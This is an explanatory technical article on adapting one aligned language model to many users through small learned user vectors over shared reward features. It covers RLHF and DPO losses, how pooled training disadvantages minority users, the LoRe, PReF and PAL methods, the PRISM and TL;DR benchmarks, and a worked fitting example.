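# Adapting one aligned language model to many users with small user vectors and frozen weights

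## Background: preference training, pooled data and the user vector

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers usually build one in two steps. The first, pretraining, fits the model to an enormous body of text, which gives it broad knowledge but leaves how it answers largely uncontrolled. The second, alignment, adjusts the model toward answers that people want. Alignment usually relies on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label recording which one a person preferred. A developer collects pairs from many people, trains the model on all of them together, and serves the same model to everyone.

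People disagree about response length, tone, caveats, politics and much else. One way to serve them better without building a model for each person is to give each a user vector, a small set of learned numbers that some part of the system uses when answering them. The shared model stays the same for everyone. This work is part of pluralistic alignment, the attempt to align AI systems with people whose values and preferences differ.

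### From preference pairs to an aligned model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) was an early large demonstration of preference training, carried out at OpenAI. The researchers took a model that could already summarise Reddit posts, showed paid labellers pairs of candidate summaries, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the labellers' choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train the summariser to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human examples. This general method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

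The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the score, or reward, of a response. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters.

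To train the reward model, one looks for weights $\phi$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y^+$ for the chosen response, $y^-$ for the rejected one and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset $D$, the loss to minimise is

$$L_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\Big].$$

The last phase changes the language model itself. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ writes $y$ in reply to $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the same model before this phase. Training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how much $\pi_\theta$ differs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalises this difference.

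Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective just described has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula yields the DPO loss:

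$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Minimising this loss raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with the largest corrections on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Most methods for individual users start from one of these two losses and add an input that represents the user.

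### What pooled training does to disagreement

Neither loss depends on who gave the label. Both therefore assume that every user has the same probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call preference uniformity in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. They grant that this assumption may be reasonable for matters like factuality and safety. It often fails for style, and they prove two results about what happens when it does.

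Suppose a prompt has one long summary and one short one, and 70% of people always prefer the long summary while 30% always prefer the short one. If $n$ people label the pair and $k$ of them choose the long summary, the total loss for a reward gap $s$ in favour of the long summary is $-k\log\sigma(s) - (n-k)\log\sigma(-s)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(s) = k/n$, the share of votes for the long summary. Here that share is 0.7, so the gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The pooled reward therefore implies that every user has a 70% chance of preferring the long summary, although each user's actual chance is either 100% or 0%.

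Pooling also produces a larger error for the minority than for the majority. The pooled probability is the average of the two groups' true probabilities, weighted by group size. If the majority makes up a share $m$ of the population, the pooled probability differs from the minority's by $m$ times the difference between the groups, and from the majority's by $1-m$ times that difference. In the example, the errors are 0.7 for the minority and 0.3 for the majority. With a 90% majority, they would be 0.9 and 0.1. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not reduce these errors.

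This algebra covers only the reward, and the language model can exaggerate the split further. By the exact solution above, a reward gap $s$ multiplies the odds of the long summary over the short one by $e^{s/\beta}$, which here equals $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$. If the odds start even, a model with $\beta = 1$ writes the long summary 70% of the time, matching the vote. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value Li and colleagues used in their summarisation experiments, the odds become 5.4 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ they become nearly 4,800 to 1, so the 30% who prefer the short summary almost never get it.

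Pooling causes a different problem when users are evenly split. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), one user prefers a formal response and another prefers a casual one. The pooled model scores the two responses about equally, which helps neither user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, points out that a user in the minority on formality, detail and communication style gets a poor fit on all three at once. Even people with common tastes can get a poor fit on some of them. If each preference split people 60 to 40, independently of the others, only about 22% of people would be in the majority on all three.

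"Majority vote" describes pooled training fairly well when there are two options, but only loosely when there are more. The vote-share proof assumes that the reward gap for each pair can take any value. But when several responses to the same prompt are compared with each other, the gaps have to add up, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that the resulting ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule that in effect ranks options by how many head-to-head comparisons they win. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people ranking three colours. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red gets 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so pooled training ranks red first even though three of the five people prefer blue.

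The same rule accounts poorly for how strongly people hold their preferences. In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning*, a minority of low-income students care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a form of US student aid, but pooled training gives their preference too little weight. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also raises the concern that contributors who understand the rule can influence the outcome by strategically choosing what to label and how.

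### The user vector and the two stages

The obvious fix is to let the reward depend on the user. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write it as $r(x,y,u)$, a function of the prompt, the response and the user $u$. Learning this function separately for each user rarely works, because one person's feedback is usually too sparse. But people resemble one another, so a method can learn what they have in common from many users and then need to learn only a little about each one.

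*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) treats $r_u(x,y) = w_u^\top R(x,y)$ as the standard form of a user's reward. A shared function $R(x,y)$ gives each response a short list of scores, called base rewards, and the user vector $w_u$ weights them. The summary example needs only one base reward, length, with a weight of +1 for people who like long summaries and −1 for the rest. Real systems have to discover the base rewards from data. A user vector can also be a soft prompt (learned vectors that are placed before the input text and don't correspond to words) or a steering direction added to the model's internal activations.

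Learning proceeds in two stages, which Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, set out plainly. The population stage uses the preference pairs $D_i$ of many users $i$ and fits the shared weights $\phi$ and all the users' vectors together:

$$\min_{\phi,\,\{w_i\}} \; \sum_i \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D_i} -\log \sigma\Big(w_i^\top\big(R_\phi(x,y^+) - R_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\Big).$$

This is the reward-model loss with a personal reward in place of the common one. Dividing by $|D_i|$, the number of pairs from user $i$, keeps users with many labelled pairs from dominating. The user stage comes later, when a new user provides a handful of labelled pairs. It minimises that user's inner sum over $w$ alone, with $\phi$ fixed. A few pairs may be enough because this stage fits only a few numbers instead of a whole network.

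*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that researchers report. For seen users, whose data was used in the population stage, accuracy measures how well the system predicts their choices on new pairs. For unseen users, the system must first estimate their weights from a few answers before it can predict their choices. If a new user hasn't answered anything yet, the system can use the average of the seen users' weights.

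### What "frozen" covers

Frozen weights are weights that training does not change. In the user stage, all shared weights are frozen. In the population stage, methods differ in which weights they freeze, so the term can be misleading.

Some methods leave the shared language model unchanged. Chen and colleagues train a small network on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a frozen pretrained model computes for a piece of text. In their experiments, Bose and colleagues train only a single linear layer on embeddings from an existing reward model. They also describe two more flexible options. One replaces the linear layer with a shallow network. The other adds LoRA adapters (small low-rank matrices added to the existing weights and trained in their place) to the reward model's earlier layers, which changes the reward model itself during the population stage. Each method produces a personal score.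 The language model that writes the text can stay unchanged if the score only selects among its outputs, as in best-of-N, where the system generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score.

Other methods retrain the shared language model once, on the whole population, and then freeze it. Li and colleagues learn a soft prompt for each user while updating the language model through LoRA. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows the same framework, including the weight updates. All users then share the new weights and differ only in their vectors. Both projects give new users a generic vector that captures what the training users had in common, without a separate stage to learn a vector for each new user.

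If the population stage has changed the language model, an improvement over the original may come mostly from the extra preference data, which benefits everyone, and little from the user vector. The fair baseline is the same starting model after pooled DPO on the same pairs. The *PRISM-X* experiment includes such a baseline.

### PRISM and the length test

Two datasets recur throughout this research. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a proposal for personal reward models, still tests on both.

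*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) records 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, had with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and about how an AI system should behave. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers stored its position as a number from 1 to 100 that the participant did not see. The best-rated model continued the conversation and offered two answers at every later turn. The dataset contains 68,371 scored responses, and two responses from the same turn form a preference pair.

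PRISM shows that people disagree about which models they prefer. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with three others. Survey participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed more about whether it matters that a model reflects their values, with an average rating of 54 and widely spread answers.

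PRISM's sample contains only English speakers and skews White, Western and educated. The models were told to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so the dataset holds little evidence about which long answers people prefer. It also has little data per person. After Bose and colleagues dropped participants with fewer than six conversations and set aside half of the remaining data for testing, they had under four training examples per user.

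The other source is the set of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues, known as TL;DR. It holds 64,832 comparisons, each with the identifier of the worker who made it. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) counts 76 workers, an average of about 850 comparisons each, which is far more than any PRISM participant supplied. The data is less useful for studying disagreement because OpenAI had trained these workers to judge as its researchers did. On a subset of comparisons, the workers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that strict labelling rubrics obscure personal differences. They cite an image dataset, Pick-a-Pic, in which 12,487 training pairs were labelled by different users, who disagreed on only 701 of them.

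Li and colleagues therefore created an artificial disagreement. They kept the posts and summaries, selected the ten workers with the most annotations, and replaced their judgements so that seven always prefer the longer summary and three always prefer the shorter. That left 23,299 training pairs, 71% of them from the seven who prefer longer summaries. The project page for *PAL* reports results on the same variant.

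Pooled DPO fails on this test much as the algebra predicts. It favours the longer summary about three times in four, so it ranks the pair correctly about 75% of the time for the majority workers and 25% for the minority. A reward that had learned the vote share perfectly would favour the longer summary every time and score 100% and 0%. The conflicting labels evidently reduced accuracy for the majority as well.

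The length test clearly shows whether a method can separate two opposed groups, but no real worker expressed these preferences. The groups differ on one easily measured property, every simulated worker is perfectly consistent, and one answer is enough to tell which group a worker belongs to. Under the minority's rule, the best summary would be an empty one. Bose and colleagues instead use TL;DR with the workers' original labels, which is a much harder task, so accuracies from the two versions are not comparable.

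## Reward models with a shared part and a short user vector

The weighted sum of base rewards comes from recommender systems. Bose and colleagues trace their version, LoRe, to collaborative ranking, which predicts how a person would rank many items from a few of that person's comparisons and many comparisons by other people. Picture a table $P$ with a row for each of $N$ users and a column for each of $M$ items, where each cell holds the value of that item to that user. Nearly all the cells are unknown. Collaborative ranking assumes that the table has low rank, which means that it is the product of two much thinner tables:

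$$P = WR, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{N\times B}, \quad R \in \mathbb{R}^{B\times M}.$$

Each column of $R$ describes an item with $B$ scores, and each row of $W$ holds one user's weights on those scores. For 1,000 users, 10,000 items and $B = 5$, the full table has 10 million cells, while $W$ and $R$ together have 55,000. All users share $R$, so one person's comparisons improve the item scores used in everyone else's predictions.

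A film service can store a column for each film, but a language model's items are pairs of prompts and responses, and almost every pair is new. Bose and colleagues put the number of possible items at $V^K$, where the vocabulary $V$ is at least 32,000 tokens and the context length $K$ is at least 2,048. LoRe therefore replaces the stored table with a function $R_\phi(x,y)$ that computes $B$ base rewards for any prompt $x$ and response $y$. User $i$'s reward is again the weighted sum $w_i^\top R_\phi(x,y)$, where $w_{i,b}$ is the weight on base reward $b$.

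### One formula in three methods

Three teams proposed this form at about the same time, as LoRe, PReF and the reward-feature model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduced PReF, and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced the reward-feature model. Barreto and colleagues say that all three have the same architecture.

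The methods differ in how much they train in the population stage. LoRe trains a single linear layer, a matrix with $B$ rows, on top of a frozen embedding of 4,096 numbers. With $B = 8$ base rewards, there are 32,768 shared numbers to learn and eight per user. Shenfeld and colleagues build their base rewards by adding a linear output layer to a Qwen 2.5 language model with 0.5 billion parameters. Barreto and colleagues replace the last layer of Gemma 1.1, a 2-billion-parameter model, with one output per base reward and train from the pretrained weights.

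The three methods also differ in which user vectors they allow. LoRe requires weights that are zero or positive and sum to one, whereas the other two allow any real numbers, so a negative weight can express a dislike. PReF can therefore handle the length test with one base reward, while LoRe needs a second one for brevity. LoRe's personal rewards are always weighted averages of the base rewards, so the difference in a user's reward between two responses can't be larger than the largest difference under any single base reward.

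In the population stage, all three methods fit the shared part and the user vectors together by maximizing the probability of the recorded choices. Suppose user $i$ chose $y^+$ over $y^-$. Let $\Delta R = R_\phi(x,y^+) - R_\phi(x,y^-)$ be the gaps in the base rewards, and let $p = \sigma(w_i^\top \Delta R)$ be the probability the model gave this choice. A plain gradient step moves $w_i$ in the direction $(1-p)\,\Delta R$ and changes the gap in base reward $b$ in proportion to $(1-p)\,w_{i,b}$. An unexpected choice therefore changes both the user vector and the shared part, with the largest changes in the base rewards that have large weights for this user. In the user stage, $R_\phi$ stays fixed, so fitting $w$ is ordinary logistic regression.

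### PAL: ideal points and prototypes

Chen and colleagues start from a different model of choice, which Clyde Coombs published in 1950. In the ideal point model, each person has an ideal and prefers whichever option lies closer to it. The version called PAL-A scores a response by its squared distance from the user's ideal point $a_i$:

$$d_i(x,y) = \lVert f(x,y) - f(a_i) \rVert^2, \qquad a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\, p_k.$$

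The shared function $f$ maps embeddings into a space where distance measures how different two texts are. The $p_k$ are $K$ shared prototypes, or typical ideal points. The user vector $w_i$ again has nonnegative weights that sum to one, so each user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes. A smaller distance $d_i$ means a better response for user $i$. With the logistic function $\sigma$, the probability that user $i$ chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ is $\sigma\big(d_i(x,y_2) - d_i(x,y_1)\big)$.

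Suppose that only length matters and a user's ideal summary has 60 words. Summaries of 20, 50 and 90 words have squared distances of 1,600, 100 and 900 from that ideal, so the user prefers the 50-word summary. A weight on length alone can't express this preference, because it always favours either the shortest or the longest summary. A weighted sum of base rewards can express it only if at least one base reward peaks at a medium length.

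The two approaches are closer than they look. Expanding the square gives

$$-d_i(x,y) = -\lVert f(x,y)\rVert^2 + 2 f(x,y)^\top f(a_i) - \lVert f(a_i)\rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in any comparison. If $f$ is linear, then $f(a_i) = \sum_k w_{i,k} f(p_k)$. Since the weights sum to one, the remaining terms are a weighted sum of the base rewards $-\lVert f(x,y)\rVert^2 + 2f(x,y)^\top f(p_k)$, which is LoRe's form. But in Chen and colleagues' language experiments, $f$ contains a two-layer network with a non-linear step, so this rewriting doesn't work. Fitting a new user's weights is then no longer logistic regression, and the fit can get stuck at a poor solution.

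PAL-B fits LoRe's form without any such condition. It replaces the fixed ideal point with a direction that depends on the prompt, blended from $K$ shared functions $g_k$:

$$s_i(x,y) = \Big\langle f(y), \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\, g_k(x) \Big\rangle = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\, \langle f(y), g_k(x)\rangle.$$

Each inner product on the right depends on the prompt and the response but not on the user, so it is a base reward. Bose and colleagues conclude that PAL-B is a special case of LoRe with $R_{\phi,k}(x,y) = \langle g_k(x), f(y)\rangle$. In Chen and colleagues' formulation of PAL-B, too, the response with the lower value is preferred. For PAL-B the sign is only a convention, because reversing the sign of every $g_k$ gives a reward for which higher is better.

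To train either version, Chen and colleagues draw a random batch of comparisons, compute each user's blend, score both responses and update the prototypes, the shared networks and the user weights together. In the summarisation experiments, they gave the user weights a learning rate 50 times that of the small networks, so that users could move between prototypes more easily. They recommend PAL-B as the default and say that PAL-A may need more engineering to work well. They also acknowledge that, because PAL blends prototypes, it can't represent a new user whose ideal lies outside the region the prototypes span.

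### Why joint training is unstable

In the population stage, both factors of $w_i^\top R_\phi$ are unknown, and the loss has many local minima, so the result can depend on where training starts. If the weights and the base-reward gaps both start near zero, neither moves much, because the gradient step for each, given above, is proportional to the other.

The product also has no unique factorisation. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

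$$w_i^\top R_\phi = \big(w_i^\top Q^{-1}\big)\big(Q R_\phi\big).$$

Doubling every base reward and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. So does mixing the base rewards and adjusting the weights to match. For example, a weight of 2 on formality and 1 on length gives the same reward as a weight of 1.5 on their sum and 0.5 on their difference. Shenfeld and colleagues found that either the weights or the base rewards tended to grow large during training, which hurt later performance. They traced the problem to the fact that many combinations of weights and base rewards give the same predictions.

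The first remedy is to start training from a better point, which comes from a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the users' labels. The label matrix has a row for each user and a column for each response pair, and an entry is 1 if the user chose the first response and 0 otherwise. The SVD finds the low-rank product closest to this matrix in squared error. The labels are a noisy substitute for the underlying probabilities, but the SVD picks up the main patterns of disagreement, and training then refines them.

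The other remedy is an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of $\sum_i \lVert w_i \rVert^2$ to the loss to discourage large weights. In theory this doesn't fix the scale, because shrinking the weights while scaling up the base rewards would keep lowering the penalty, but it seems to be enough in practice. Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models with different random seeds for each variant, and results varied more when they removed the penalty. Removing the SVD initialization increased the variation much more, especially for new users.

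The SVD initialization needs several users to label the same pairs, but PRISM's participants each wrote their own prompts, so their labels don't overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models play PRISM users and label the responses, which gave them 50 users' preferences per prompt. Bose and colleagues trained LoRe on PRISM's original labels, so overlap isn't strictly necessary to train this kind of model. Base rewards are computed from the text, so they can link users who never saw the same response.

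### How many base rewards

A longer user vector can capture finer differences between people, but it takes more labels to estimate. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of base rewards on their extended PRISM data, with 40 answers from each new user. Accuracy levelled off beyond about six base rewards. The singular values of the training labels also flattened at about that number, so a developer might use these values to choose the number of base rewards before training.

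Simulated users supplied the added labels, and more answers might have supported more base rewards, so six base rewards is not an estimate of how many ways people differ. Barreto and colleagues built simulated users from 13 properties of text, yet their model performed best under strong disagreement when it had at least 32 base rewards. Perhaps the learned features don't correspond one-to-one to the properties behind the labels. Barreto and colleagues also warn that with too many features, the model can turn into a set of separate reward models, one for each training user.

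### PAL on the length test

Chen and colleagues ran the length test with its ten workers as the seen users. The unseen users were 31 other workers, whose choices they relabelled in the same way, with about 70% preferring long summaries. PAL had two prototypes and a 350-million-parameter language model as its backbone. They compared it with P-DPO, the soft-prompt approach of Li and colleagues, which used a 6.7-billion-parameter model.

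| Method | Seen users (%) | Unseen users (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| P-DPO | 91.0 | 55.3 |
| PAL-A, trained backbone | 90.0 | 73.4 |
| PAL-B, frozen backbone | 79.5 | 74.7 |
| PAL-B, trained backbone | 92.8 | 91.6 |

The 36-point gap on unseen users is not a fair comparison, because PAL was fitted to ten labels from each new user, while P-DPO used none and gave them all the same generic soft prompt. The gap shows how much ten labels help, but not whether PAL uses them better than P-DPO would. The scores for seen users are easier to compare, and PAL leads there by less than two points. The two methods still do different tasks, since P-DPO trains a model that writes text and PAL only scores it.

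A better test of the user vector is PAL with a single prototype, which can't represent differences between users. With one prototype, PAL-B with a trained backbone reached only 60.0% on seen users, so the second prototype accounts for nearly 33 points. Training the backbone added 13 points for seen users and 17 for unseen ones. PAL-A's accuracy on unseen users was 73.4% with ten labels each and still only 74.4% with 100, so a shortage of labels can't explain why it was low.

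Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on pairs of generated images. On Pick-a-Pic, where different users rarely disagree, PAL-B reached 70.5%, against 68.0% for an established scorer with far more trained parameters. PAL-B used a single prototype, so this result doesn't measure personalisation. As in the length test, the researchers then created disagreement themselves, this time by adding red or blue tints to the images and assigning each user a favourite colour. At the strongest setting, PAL scored 95.2% and a pooled model 75.4%.

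### PReF's comparison

PAL did much worse in Shenfeld and colleagues' test. They defined seven attributes, such as length and formality, each with two opposite traits, and gave every simulated user two traits. A language model played each of the 84 resulting users and labelled 100 response pairs per user. The table shows results for new users after 5, 10 or 20 answers. VPL uses an encoder network to infer the user from examples.

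| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77 | 83 | 85 |
| VPL | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| PAL | 56 | 59 | 61 |

It is unclear what these percentages measure, because the paper's text calls them AUC (how well a score separates preferred from rejected responses) but the table's caption calls them win rates against the original model's responses. On either measure 50% means no benefit, so PAL barely helped after five answers. Shenfeld and colleagues gave every method the same number of tuning runs, but the users were close to PReF's own assumption, since each user's taste combined two traits from a short shared list.

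### LoRe and reward features in their authors' tests

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with pooled training and PAL on three datasets, using the same frozen embeddings for all of them. One dataset, PersonalLLM, contains prompts with eight responses each, scored by ten existing reward models. Each simulated user's preferences are a randomly weighted sum of those ten scores, so LoRe's central assumption holds exactly on this dataset. The researchers created 1,000 seen users with 45 labelled prompts each and 1,000 unseen users with 9 each. When users were most diverse, LoRe reached 93.3% on unseen users, against 86.4% for pooled training and 86.5% for PAL. When users were much more alike, its lead over pooled training shrank to three points.

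For TL;DR, Bose and colleagues kept 40 workers with their original labels and split them into 20 seen and 20 unseen users. With 100 training labels per seen user and 50 labels from each unseen one, LoRe scored 66.2% on unseen users and pooled training 60.0%. On PRISM's unseen users, LoRe scored 71.0% and pooled training 61.0%, even though each new user supplied fewer than four examples on average. PAL nearly matched LoRe on PRISM's seen users, at 70.8%, but dropped to 59.0% on unseen ones.

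Barreto and colleagues assigned each simulated user a like or dislike for each of 13 response properties, including length, number of adverbs and how many words are synonyms of words in the prompt. This allows 8,192 different users. The users labelled 60,829 training pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and the researchers tested on 500 new users. With ten labels from each new user, a model with 32 base rewards predicted about 70% of their choices.

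The most useful comparison for the population stage is with a pooled reward model that Barreto and colleagues trained and then refitted to each new user, changing only its last layer. Refitting did no better than leaving the pooled model unchanged. The pooled model's features evidently did not include what these users disagreed about. Methods that fitted a small network along with the user's weights also did poorly, probably because ten labels are too few for so many parameters.

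Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models, trained on human labels, as simulated users to get closer to real preferences. They held out one model at a time and fitted user weights for it from 50 examples. The reward-feature model matched or beat the baselines in most cases. The test included only pairs on which at least three of the models disagreed with the majority.

### What happened when other teams reran the methods

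Each method looks strongest in its own paper, so later reruns are valuable. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested LoRe and PAL on four datasets. Two of them, TL;DR and Chatbot Arena (a site where visitors compare answers from two chatbots), contain choices by real people. The table compares the *PerSPL* results for unseen users with those of Bose and colleagues. The PersonalLLM rows use the setting with the most similar users, and the TL;DR rows use 100 training labels per seen user.

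| Test | Pooled (%) | PAL (%) | LoRe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, Bose and colleagues | 93.1 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| PersonalLLM, Xu and colleagues | 89.0 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| TL;DR, Bose and colleagues | 60.0 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| TL;DR, Xu and colleagues | 64.3 | 56.4 | 68.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, Xu and colleagues | 78.1 | 58.4 | 78.4 |

LoRe kept an advantage of about four points on TL;DR. On Chatbot Arena its advantage was only 0.3 points, far less than the variation of two to three points between runs. Each new user there supplied 12 labelled pairs, three times as many as in PRISM, so scarce labels alone don't explain the difference. Perhaps most Chatbot Arena users agree about which answer is better.

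PAL's weaker backbone may account for much of its drop in scores. Xu and colleagues ran PAL on its original 350-million-parameter backbone, while LoRe and the pooled model used embeddings from a stronger reward model. When Bose and colleagues gave PAL the same embeddings as LoRe, it beat pooled training on TL;DR by about five points.

Two other reruns also included PReF. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, the proposed method beat PAL, LoRe and PReF on PersonalLLM, TL;DR and PRISM, for both seen and unseen users. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested PAL, PReF and LoRe on the same frozen embeddings with about 2.8 million parameters each, and all three scored below the paper's own ranking model on every dataset. These reruns also come from papers promoting their own methods, so their results aren't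 neutral either.

PerSPL, a method by Xu and colleagues, keeps LoRe's reward formula and adds unlabelled responses as training data. Preference pairs fix only the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so a model can score one pair 101 and 100 and another pair 1 and 0 and rank both correctly. It is then impossible to tell whether a single response with a score of 50 is good or bad. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each labelled pair toward zero, which makes scores comparable across prompts. It then learns from each user's labelled pairs which scores usually belong to chosen responses, and marks unlabelled responses as liked or disliked when the score is clear enough. Accuracy on unseen users rose from 68.4% to 70.1% on TL;DR and from 78.4% to 81.0% on Chatbot Arena, with no more labels from users.

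### Base rewards that people can read

Users can interpret a weight only if they can interpret the base reward it applies to. Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the responses with the highest and lowest scores along each main direction of their base rewards and asked it to label the direction. Some of the labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched attributes the researchers had built into the data. But the ordinary loss does not favour interpretable base rewards, because mixing them need not change any prediction.

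Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, changed the loss to favour them. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which each expert is a small reward function $r_k$ on a frozen backbone and a router assigns the weights:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, r_k(x,y).$$

The router's weights $\pi_k(x)$ depend on the prompt, unlike a LoRe user's weights. The population stage uses ordinary preference pairs with no record of who labelled them. Wang and colleagues add three terms to the loss. The first rewards the router for using few experts per prompt, and the second rewards it for using all experts about equally across a batch. The third penalises correlation between the experts' reward gaps, so that the experts learn different things.

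They tested this on Reddit-style questions from four categories, including cooking and fiction, without giving the model the categories. Of the 50 prompts with the highest router weight for each expert, an average of 84.8% belonged to the expert's main category, compared with 60.8% in a standard mixture. However, overall accuracy was 2.7 points lower. In a separate test on a larger collection of preference data, the experts matched descriptions of kinds of prompt, such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". From such an expert, we can tell which prompts a preference applies to, but not necessarily what the user likes.

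Separating the experts also made the model easier to adapt. Wang and colleagues froze them and adjusted only the router, using 50 examples for each of seven target preferences, such as humour or scientific rigour. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%. With the same architecture and procedure, the standard mixture rose by 9.6 points to 53.5%. This seems to conflict with Barreto and colleagues' finding that features from pooled training don't help with new users. The added terms may explain part of the difference, since they separate the experts even without user identities. Each target was also a single named quality, whereas a user combines many. On PersonalLLM's simulated users, the sparse experts gained only 2.5 points, and the standard mixture lost 0.7.

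## Fitting a new user's vector from a few answers

Because the base rewards are fixed in the user stage, each answer from a new user reduces to a short list of numbers: the base rewards of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. Write $d_t$ for these differences in the user's $t$-th answer. The model gives that answer the probability $\sigma(w^\top d_t)$. To fit the user vector $w$ to $n$ answers, one minimises

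$$L(w) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log\big(1 + e^{-w^\top d_t}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

This is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which Shenfeld and colleagues use for the user stage of PReF. It has one unknown per base reward, often fewer than ten in total. Its loss is convex (bowl-shaped), unlike the loss in joint training, and has exactly one minimum for any positive $\lambda$.

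### Four answers, worked through

Suppose there are two base rewards, detail and formality, and a new user answers four questions.

| Answer | Difference in detail | Difference in formality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1 |

The user twice chose the more detailed of two equally formal responses. In the other two comparisons, the user chose the less formal response, even when it was less detailed.

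We start from $w = (0,0)$ and ignore the penalty for now. Every answer then has a probability of 50%, so each one contributes half its difference to the gradient. The differences add up to $(2,-2)$, so one gradient step of size 1 gives $w = (1,-1)$, which means that this user likes detail and dislikes formality. Suppose the first response in a new pair is half a unit more detailed and half a unit less formal, so $d = (0.5,-0.5)$. Then $w^\top d = 1$, and the model predicts a 73% probability that the user will choose the first response. A pooled vector of $(1,1)$, from a population that likes both qualities, gives $w^\top d = 0$ and a probability of 50%.

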